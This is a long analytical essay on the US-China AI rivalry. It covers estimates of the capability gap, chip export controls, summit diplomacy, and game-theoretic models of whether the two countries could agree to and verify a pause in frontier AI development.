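| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Similar tests, matched to earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Barry on GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford HAI | Ratings from users who choose the better of two answers | 2.7% |

Stanford's 2.7% gap is easy to misread. Leading models score around 1,500 on ratings of this kind, so the gap is about 40 points, and the leader would win roughly 56% of comparisons. The percentage also depends on where the scale begins, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut it to 1.6% without changing the models. A user with an ordinary question may not notice a difference that matters a great deal in a cyberattack. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called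 it the lowest on record. Stanford's figure in March was already lower, so the two probably measure different things.

Public tests also overstate the ability of models whose developers have prepared them for those tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on published competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 41.7% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI had never published. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the weight. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, although the new index also gives more weight to practical tasks.

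The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and how the model compares with American ones depends heavily on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. The British and American governments then had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

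The comparison also depends on when it is made. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap might widen to nine months. All these estimates leave out models that companies have not released, such as Anthropic's Mythos before June.

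The evidence best supports an American lead of six to eight months in released models. That figure measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Suppose American models improved by 2 points a month for four months and then by 4 points a month for three, while Chinese models improved by 2 points a month throughout. A Chinese model that matches the American one of seven months ago is 20 points behind, so at 2 points a month it needs ten months to reach today's American level. If American progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei says, the lead would last longer than the usual estimates suggest.

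### Chip controls and their reversals

American controls targeted particular companies and transactions in President Trump's first term, and the Biden administration turned them into general rules, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. From October 2022 those rules barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there.

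In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, soon after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. In August the government asked for 15% of the revenue in return. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for 25%. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) recorded Amodei comparing such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

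Huang argued that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they could not buy American ones, and that the United States would be stronger if the world's developers depended on its technology. *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, published in 2025 by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quoted an expert who made a similar case on the first point, saying that blockades would force Chinese companies to speed up their own research. But China was trying to replace foreign chips anyway. In July 2025, weeks after the H20 licences returned, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and they later discouraged companies from buying it.

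Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's freedom to approve sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy many chips, supported it. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026.

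Tom's Hardware reported in November that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules for Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, after a scandal involving Huang and a company called Megaspeed. Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, reportedly delayed new models as a result. American developers are also trying to prevent distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a better one. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

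China responded by proposing its own export controls. On 16 October its commerce ministry published a draft that would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Beijing could also offer to relax the controls in a future negotiation.

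### What the leaders wrote and what they said

Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that hopes for a serious agreement were low because both countries saw AI as decisive for military and economic power. Afterwards the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

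The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not describe any. China's official account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

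An official can drop or reinterpret a spoken promise more easily than a written one. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Bessent's version would cover many more decisions, but nobody has published its terms. None of the statements from September or November limits how either country trains, tests or releases models.

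Chatham House explains why neither government would accept enforceable limits. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it sees little reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

### How Beijing answered the call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate on pacing AI development, but he also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking machines. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. To a Chinese official, these proposals meant a slower race in which China stayed behind.

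Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times that called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector" and a veiled plan to contain China. Alberto quotes another passage, which accused the United States of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold back Chinese AI.

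These replies object to the chip restrictions and to American control of the rules, but they don't deny that AI is dangerous. On the day the essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published a warning about the risks of AI in foreign hands. In July, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, had also pointed to American military use, citing a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask why a company whose model is reportedly used to attack foreign networks should help decide how fast China develops AI.

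China has made its own proposals since October 2023, when it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for prudence in military uses. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, spokesman Lin Jian announced (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*, 2026). Four days before the announcement, he had said that China opposed "conducting technological blockade" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). In September, Xi offered the BRICS group of emerging economies an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026).

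Each country therefore favours rules that would restrict it little. China, which leads in open models but lacks chips, proposes to spread open models and remove restrictions on chips. Many American safety worries concern open models, which developers cannot recall once they are released. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare. A common rule that delayed open releases would reduce the danger from open models for everyone, but it would mainly restrict Chinese companies. It is hard to tell from public statements whether Beijing is bargaining over terms or has no interest in a deal, and the Soviet counterproposal in 1946 raised a similar doubt.

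### When the rival's gain counts as a loss

The bargaining examples so far have assumed that each party cares only about its own result. Governments that may one day fight each other also care about relative position. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, expressed this as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. If a deal gives the United States 4 and China 6, an American government with k = 1 values it at 2 and accepts. With k = 3 it values the deal at −2 and refuses, though the deal would leave it 4 better off in absolute terms.

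Better terms can sometimes solve the problem. If both governments have k = 3, each will accept any deal that gives it at least about 4.3 of the total of 10, so China could save the agreement by giving up 0.3. As k grows, the range of deals that both will accept shrinks towards an equal split, but it does not disappear as long as the parties can divide the gains finely.

A lead in AI is difficult to divide like that. As with companies, a freeze would preserve the gap and a common ceiling would let the follower catch up. Either could make both countries much safer, but each would give one of them a reason to object. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the size of the gap to also affect what negotiators want. A country far ahead can wait for good evidence that the danger has fallen before it agrees to loosen the limits, even if that evidence is hard to verify.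 In a closer race, the parties would put more weight on conditions that everyone can check.

Robert Powell (1991) argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that states worry about a partner's gains when the partner could turn them into a military threat. In Grieco's terms, k should be high for model capability and low for a telephone line. This fits the record of the two summits, where the countries could agree on an incident channel because it makes neither stronger against the other. Amodei uses similar reasoning when he says that a pacing agreement with China needs either "ironclad verifiability" or limits so modest that cheating would not be a mortal military threat, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

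Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models. She wrote that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might control them both. If both governments came to see uncontrolled AI as a greater threat than each other, k would fall and more agreements would become possible.

Qian doubts that a larger lead would have the same effect. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She argues that in practice the target is always a larger lead, because Americans worry about China's talent, data and electricity as well as its models. She gives reasons to discount each of these worries. On talent, for example, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there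 in 2025.

### Trading chips for safety

Two governments that cannot agree on one issue may be able to reach a deal that covers two. Negotiators call this issue linkage, and Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out its economics in 1979. For example, if the United States wants China to test its models before release and delay dangerous ones, and China wants advanced chips, they might trade one for the other.

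| | United States | China | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| China accepts the safety commitments | +5 | −2 | China refuses |
| The United States licenses chips | −2 | +4 | The United States refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +2 | |

Neither concession would work alone, but both governments gain from the package. Chips are a natural offer because China lacks them and the United States does not have to pay anyone to supply them. The two governments have also traded concessions on export controls before. In South Korea in October 2025, China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

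The argument against the trade is that letting China have the chips may hurt the United States more than the table assumes. If the harm were 6 instead of 2, the package would leave the United States 1 worse off. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). If Chinese developers used the new chips to cut a seven-month gap to four, the United States would have obtained restraint from China by giving up three months in which American companies could slow down safely.

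This argument is strong if China's promise is weak. But the American lead is well under a year, so using all of it would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. American companies could work at half speed for 14 months, but they would still gain only seven months unless Chinese developers also slowed because they had fewer new American models to learn from. Without that slowdown, the United States needs Chinese restraint and has to offer something in return.

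The order of steps matters here, as it did in 1946. China can stop testing its models next year, but the United States cannot take back chips it has delivered. In the South Korean deal, either side could quickly restore its restrictions. Washington could reduce the risk by licensing chips in small batches, or by renting China computing power in data centres outside its borders and cutting off access if it broke its promises. Rented computing power may be the best thing the United States can offer, but Amodei wants stricter limits on it and the Commerce Department has already imposed some.

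The administration has so far sold access to chips for a share of the revenue instead of for safety commitments. Each sale leaves it with less to offer in a later safety negotiation. Waiting also weakens its position, because the offer will lose value as Huawei's chips improve.

### Divided governments at the table

Negotiators also need support at home. Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international bargaining as a game played at two tables, in which a leader can offer only what domestic groups will accept. In the United States, Nvidia would gain from a deal that allowed more chip exports, while Anthropic wants tighter controls. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits export controls with protecting democracies' lead in computing power.

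Anthropic also benefits commercially when Chinese rivals lack chips. But Amodei said in January that the company had "almost never lost a deal" to them, so it may have had little to gain from weakening them further. It has also given up customers by refusing to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they are based. Nvidia has a more direct interest, but Huang's prediction about Chinese chips could still be right.

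Trump belongs to neither camp. He allowed chip sales that Anthropic opposed and rejected the slowdown that Anthropic proposed, writing that only China was happy about it. Other American companies may find the rivalry useful for arguing against regulation at home. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, asks in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* whose agendas the rivalry serves.

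China has its own divisions, though outsiders see less of them. Developers such as Zhipu want the best foreign chips now, while Huawei gains if they have to buy Chinese ones. The draft export controls could also conflict with Xi's promise to share open models, since companies would have to work out whether a new release needed a licence. The ministry tried to limit this conflict by exempting published technology and offering simpler licences for open-source exports.

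These divisions shrink the set of possible deals. If Congress could block chip exports, Beijing would have to wonder whether an American president could deliver the chips he had promised. An American negotiator could also demand stronger safety commitments by saying that Congress would reject anything less. Putnam argued that a leader with little freedom at home gets better terms if the talks succeed, but that the talks are more likely to fail. If Xi's negotiators could not accept foreign inspectors and Trump's could not promise chips, the two sides might agree on little more than statements and a hotline.

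## A pause between a leader and a follower: what growing capability does to the bargain

The United States and China could both want a pause in frontier AI, win support for it at home, and still fail to agree because neither trusted the bargain to last. A country that accepts a deal today may be much stronger or weaker when the time comes to keep it. The results of several formal models differ on whether more capable AI makes such a deal easier or harder to sustain.

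### When power shifts too fast

A state that is gaining power would promise its rival generous terms forever to avoid a fight now, but both know it will want to rewrite those terms once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be before this commitment problem causes war, even between states that know everything about each other.

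In his model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. A benefit one period later is worth δ times as much, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either state can go to war at any time. War destroys part of the benefit but secures an expected payoff, M₁ for the first state and M₂ for the second. If the first state is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

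The left side is the growth in what the rising state could take by force, and the right side is what the two states together save by not fighting.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that the benefit is worth 10, and war destroys a fifth of it. The first state has a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance from the next period onwards. If they fight now, the first state can expect 2.4 and the second 5.6, and war destroys the other 2. By the next period the first state could expect 5.6 from a war, which is worth 5.04 today. This increase of 2.64 is larger than the 2 that war destroys, so the second state attacks now.

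The second state attacks because the first cannot offer enough. The most the first state can offer is the whole benefit this period, worth 1, plus whatever it will not be able to seize later, worth 0.9 × (10 − 5.6) = 3.96. The total of 4.96 is less than the 5.6 the second state expects from war. A lasting split of 6 to 4 would leave both better off, but the first state would break it. If the first state's chance of winning rose by only 10 points a period instead, the increase would never exceed 0.48 and the two could stay at peace.

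For states that care a great deal about the future, a deal fails when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is a single rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. In a dispute over AI, racing corresponds to war, and the risk of catastrophe to the fraction destroyed. If a race carries a 10% risk of ruining everything, a deal fails when the parties expect a shift of more than 11 percentage points. At a 20% risk the limit is 25 points, and at 40% it is 67. A deal can therefore survive a larger expected shift when racing is more dangerous. The comparison is loose, because rivals can stop racing and negotiate again, whereas war in Powell's model eliminates the loser.

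Either side may fear that its bargaining position will get worse. A leader may see a follower catching up, or a follower may see the leader's AI speeding up the leader's research. Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Concessions that shift power gradually need not cause a war, but one that shifts power suddenly can. Advanced chips are also a source of power, which is another reason to license them in small batches.

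### A longer future in the laboratory

A long future helps parties keep a deal but, as Fearon argued, also makes them haggle for longer over its terms. When power is shifting, a long future has another bad effect, because a party that expects to lose ground will suffer from its weakness for longer. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) with students who played for money.

In each period, one player proposed how to divide a prize of 1 point, worth a dollar, and the other accepted or refused. A refusal cost both players 0.2 points and set off a lottery for the prize in that period and all later ones. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first period and 70% afterwards, so the responder knew that waiting would weaken its position. After each period, a computer continued the game with a probability of 0.3 for one group of 36 players and 0.7 for another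 group of 36. Everyone played against 11 different opponents, then did so again.

The theory predicts that a responder will refuse every first offer if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the chance of continuing, p₁ and p₂ are the proposer's early and later chances in the lottery, and c is the cost of refusing. With the long future, the left side is 0.19 and the right side 0.018, so every first offer should fail. With the short future, the left side is −0.09 and the right side 0.098, so an offer of 0.73 should succeed.

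| First offers refused, second time through | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| Offers of at least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The difference is clear for generous offers but only suggestive for all offers together (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The first time through, players refused 55% of all offers with the short future and 54% with the long one. They apparently had to learn how much the coming shift would hurt them. In a separate test, students who had attended a lecture on repeated games refused offers 9 percentage points more often than those who had not, but with so few students the result could be due to chance.

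Behaviour was also much less extreme than the theory predicts. Players with a long future still accepted more than a third of first offers. Proposers with a short future offered only 0.63 on average, even after practice, which helps explain why so many responders refused. The experiment supports the direction of Powell's argument but gives little idea of how often real governments would refuse. If governments behave like the players, those that expect AI to shape world power for decades will be especially reluctant to sign terms that let a rival overtake them.

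### How much a state must fear disaster

Formal work on AI races often starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, competitors neglect safety to get ahead, and learning more about each other's progress can make this worse. The model did not allow the harm from losing control of AI to exceed the benefit of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues remove that limit and calculate how much a state must fear disaster before it will pause.

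In the model, two states each either race or pause on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If it is unsafe, both states lose C. The AI is always safe if the winner paused, and safe with probability s if the winner raced. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest, so one of the two still wins eventually.

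If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is uncertainty about the technology. For the follower, P is one minus that number. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from P to

Pᴿ = P/[P + (1 − P)e^(−B)], with B = (1 − s)/σ.

A state will match its rival's pause if it does at least as well by pausing as by racing alone:

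P + (1 − P)(1 − W) ≥ Pᴿ[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − Pᴿ)(1 − W).

Solving for C gives

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1.

In the first example, the winner takes everything (W = 1), racing is safe 85% of the time, and σ is 0.1. If two equal states both pause, each wins half the time. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%, made up of a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% chance of disaster. Each state therefore matches the other's pause if C, the harm from losing control, is at least 1.59 times the value of winning.

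If one state leads by 0.2, it wins 88% of the time when both pause. Racing alone would raise this to 97%, but some of those wins would end in disaster, leaving it with a safe win only 83% of the time. The leader therefore prefers to match a pause even if disaster does no harm beyond the loss of the prize. The follower could raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone, so it will match the leader's pause only if C, the harm from disaster beyond the lost prize, is at least 3.56.

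Pausing while the other side races takes more fear. It requires

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

| Cost of disaster at which a state pauses | Equal states | Leader by 0.2 | Follower by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival also pauses | 1.59 | Any cost | 3.56 |
| If the rival races | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

Equal states have a trust problem when C is between 1.59 and 8.86, because each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race otherwise. If one state is ahead and C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower races to overtake it. Above 3.56 both pause, and the follower has no reason to doubt the leader's intentions.

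The thresholds fall if winning matters less or the technology is harder to predict. For equal states, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 1.59 to 0.81, and raising σ to 0.2 reduces it to 0.76. Growing capability may raise the thresholds by making victory more decisive and the path to superintelligence clearer.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing too, and point to opinion polls, warnings by researchers and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. That evidence shows more concern about disaster but does not compare it with the perceived value of winning, which may also have risen. They also treat the contest as a single choice between two options, although governments could race for a while and pause later.

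### Why the leader is sometimes the reluctant party

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of "hardware-enabled guarantees", expect the leader to be harder to persuade. Such guarantees would come from a processor attached to an AI chip that could prove how a country had used the chip, or block forbidden uses. They value a treaty at 1 for each side, winning the race at U, and both defeat and catastrophe at zero. A state keeps the treaty, or joins it, as long as

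U × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × (its chance of winning) < 1.

With U at 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state prefers the treaty if its chance of winning a race is below 74%. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing and refuse. If the chance of catastrophe rose to 20%, racing would be worth 0.96 and the leader would join.

The result differs from that of Roussel and colleagues because a mutual pause in their model preserves the lead, so the leader still wins 88% of the time and does so safely, whereas Aarne and Petrie's treaty requires a leader with an 80% chance of victory to share control equally.

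The leader and the follower also need different remedies. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower always prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, and hesitates only because it would do better still by racing while the leader waited. Inspection can remove that temptation. The leader needs better terms, because an equal treaty gives it less than it expects from a race, even if nobody cheats.

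Such terms often exist. In the example above, the leader expects 1.08 from a race and the follower 0.27, while the treaty is worth 2 in total. If they could divide that value freely, any split giving the leader between 54% and 86.5% would leave both better off than racing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions. Powell's argument is a reason to write those concessions into the rules, perhaps as a larger allowance of computing power for the leader, because a follower that had caught up might stop making them.

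### When fear does not slow the race

In both of these models, enough fear of disaster makes restraint attractive. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that fear may have no effect once a race is under way. Two rivals are about to deploy a system worth V, which is safe with probability π. The first to deploy pays I, and a failure costs each of them D. If the second receives a share S of a safe system's value, the payoffs are

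first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], no matter how large D is.

For example, let π be 0.8, I be 8, D be 100 and S be zero. Going first is better than going second if V is above 10, but it is profitable only if V is above 35. If V is 20, the first to deploy loses 12 and the second loses 20, so each rushes to deploy first even though both will lose. Doubling D raises the threshold for making a profit from 35 to 60, but going first is still better than going second whenever V is above 10.

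Fear can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer. If a rival expects its own system to be safe 85% of the time and the other side's to be safe 75% of the time, it gains another 10 from going first when D is 100. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified competing at the frontier partly by their concern for safety.

These conclusions assume that somebody will deploy, so neither side can choose the outcome a pause would provide, in which both wait. Tan accepts that models in which states choose before the race begins can reach a different result. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether one side's restraint can still lead the other to hold back. Tan also expects smaller disasters to leave the race unchanged. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some work while rivals continued, but the halts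 were short, so they are only weak evidence against this prediction.

Tan's model also supports sharing the gains. In the example, guaranteeing the second mover about 42% of the value would remove the range in which both rush and lose money.

### A pause with a clock

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, AI is trained only in audited clusters, and research is done openly.

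Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tests whether two countries would keep such a deal voluntarily. The follower starts six months behind the leader and advances in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn. With the follower's own research running at a constant speed a, its catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a),

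where G is the gap and δ is now the fraction of it that the follower closes each month by learning. If about 80% of its progress comes from the leader, a six-month lead lasts 12 months after the leader stops.

The leader could therefore pause alone for a year without being overtaken. In Gan's simulations, this would cut the risk of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a one-year joint pause would cut it to 27%. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, which would cut the risk to 7% if it lasted two years and 2.3% if it lasted three. These figures assume that the first country to complete its development ends the danger from the other. If both complete their development, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

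The longer a pause lasts, the faster a follower can catch up by cheating. The countries stop improving their models, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, while one that cheats after a year needs 8.61 months and one that cheats after two years needs 5.74, although its models are no closer to the leader's. The leader's response window is the time it has to act after the follower secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart.

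Gan then asks how much each country would give up to detect cheating. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth 4, split equally between them unless one successfully breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing lowers it by 0.8.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
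|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

For example, a joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without inspections, each country would advance no matter what the other did, and both would end up with 1.0.

Inspectors uncover a violation at an average rate of m findings a month. If they do so within the response window w, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. The cheater escapes detection with probability e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

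m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w.

Inspection costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed | Value of the deal after inspection costs |
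|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The deal is worth more than a race, which is worth 1.0, until month 18.9. After that, enough inspection is still possible but costs more than the agreement is worth. If inspection cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the example's 36-month pause is left that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. If inspection cost twice as much, there would be no agreement at all. With a two-month delay in restarting, the deal would beat a race only until month 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

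None of these dates comes near Plan A's five years, but they are not forecasts for Plan A. Gan's example starts the pause at a lower capability level than Plan A does, when AI has just automated machine learning engineering, and Plan A might make inspection much cheaper. Plan A's open research could also shorten the response window if it gave a cheating follower more to learn from.

### What the dates depend on

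Gan states that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. Small changes to them affect the last date. If the leader expects 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the last date falls to month 10.8, because the follower gets less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. In Fearon's enforcement model, uneven deals were also harder to sustain.

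The inspections in the example are also weak. At the start of the pause, they catch a cheater in time in only 32% of cases. That removes the profit from cheating on average, but a government might not accept a 68% chance that a secret breakout would succeed. Limiting that chance to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. The model also includes only the money spent on inspection, not the risk that inspectors would learn military secrets, which worried the Soviet Union in 1946.

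A temporary lead may be less valuable than Gan's example assumes. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader didn't respond, the follower would overtake the paused leader within a year. But once ahead, it would have nobody to learn from, and the leader would still reach the final level of capability first, in month 39.6, after restarting on schedule. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a country can turn a brief lead into a lasting advantage, perhaps through a cyberattack or military pressure. If what matters is reaching the final level first, this follower has much less reason to cheat.

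Equal rivals avoid some disputes over terms but have less time to respond. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection, which is too much for an agreement to be possible at the example's prices. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, equal states can both pause once the cost of disaster reaches 1.59, whereas the cost must reach 3.56 before the follower in the unequal example can pause. Below 1.59, equal states both race, and between 1.59 and 8.86 each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Inspection could supply that trust, but Gan's results suggest that closely matched rivals would need more inspection.

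Each of these models also treats a country as a single decision-maker, which Powell shows can mislead. In his example, a governing faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles may choose war even when the country as a whole would gain from peace. A government that expected to win an election by promising victory in AI would have a similar reason to reject a pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that short American election cycles could have this effect.

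### How a pause ends

Both countries will want to know how they can leave. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most instead set rules for a single member's withdrawal. For AI, Finke proposes a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A member could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

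The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If construction became faster, the period would be too long. Four months is also shorter than the 6.89-month critical window in Gan's example. This is dangerous if a withdrawing state prepares in secret and gives notice when it is ready, but not if it prepares only after giving notice, since others can restart at the same time.

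In Gan's model, a fixed end date protects the last months of the pause, because a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the restart. But Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to expire would spend those months preparing for a burst of development. Members would also have to vote on renewal after their relative power had changed, so the party that had gained could demand better terms.

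Chips that enforce the rules could make leaving an agreement harder. Aarne and Petrie describe rules that expire unless several governments approve an extension. If the rules expire, the chips stop working or allow only limited uses. A government that wanted to race could not simply leave and keep using its whole stock of chips. But each government whose approval is needed could threaten to shut down the industry unless the others met its demands. A country that secretly defeated the controls would gain a large advantage, since they would still restrict its rivals' chips.

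### Higher stakes, greater fear and less time

More capable AI could raise the value of winning, increase the danger of a race and shorten the time to respond. Gan's formulas can show how each change affects the bargain if everything else stays the same.

| Change to the example | Response window needed | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Control is worth 8 instead of 4 | 8.91 months | About month 11 |
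| A race carries a 50% risk instead of 40% | 4.93 months | About month 28 |
| Both of these changes | 6.15 months | About month 22 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | Month 10.9 |

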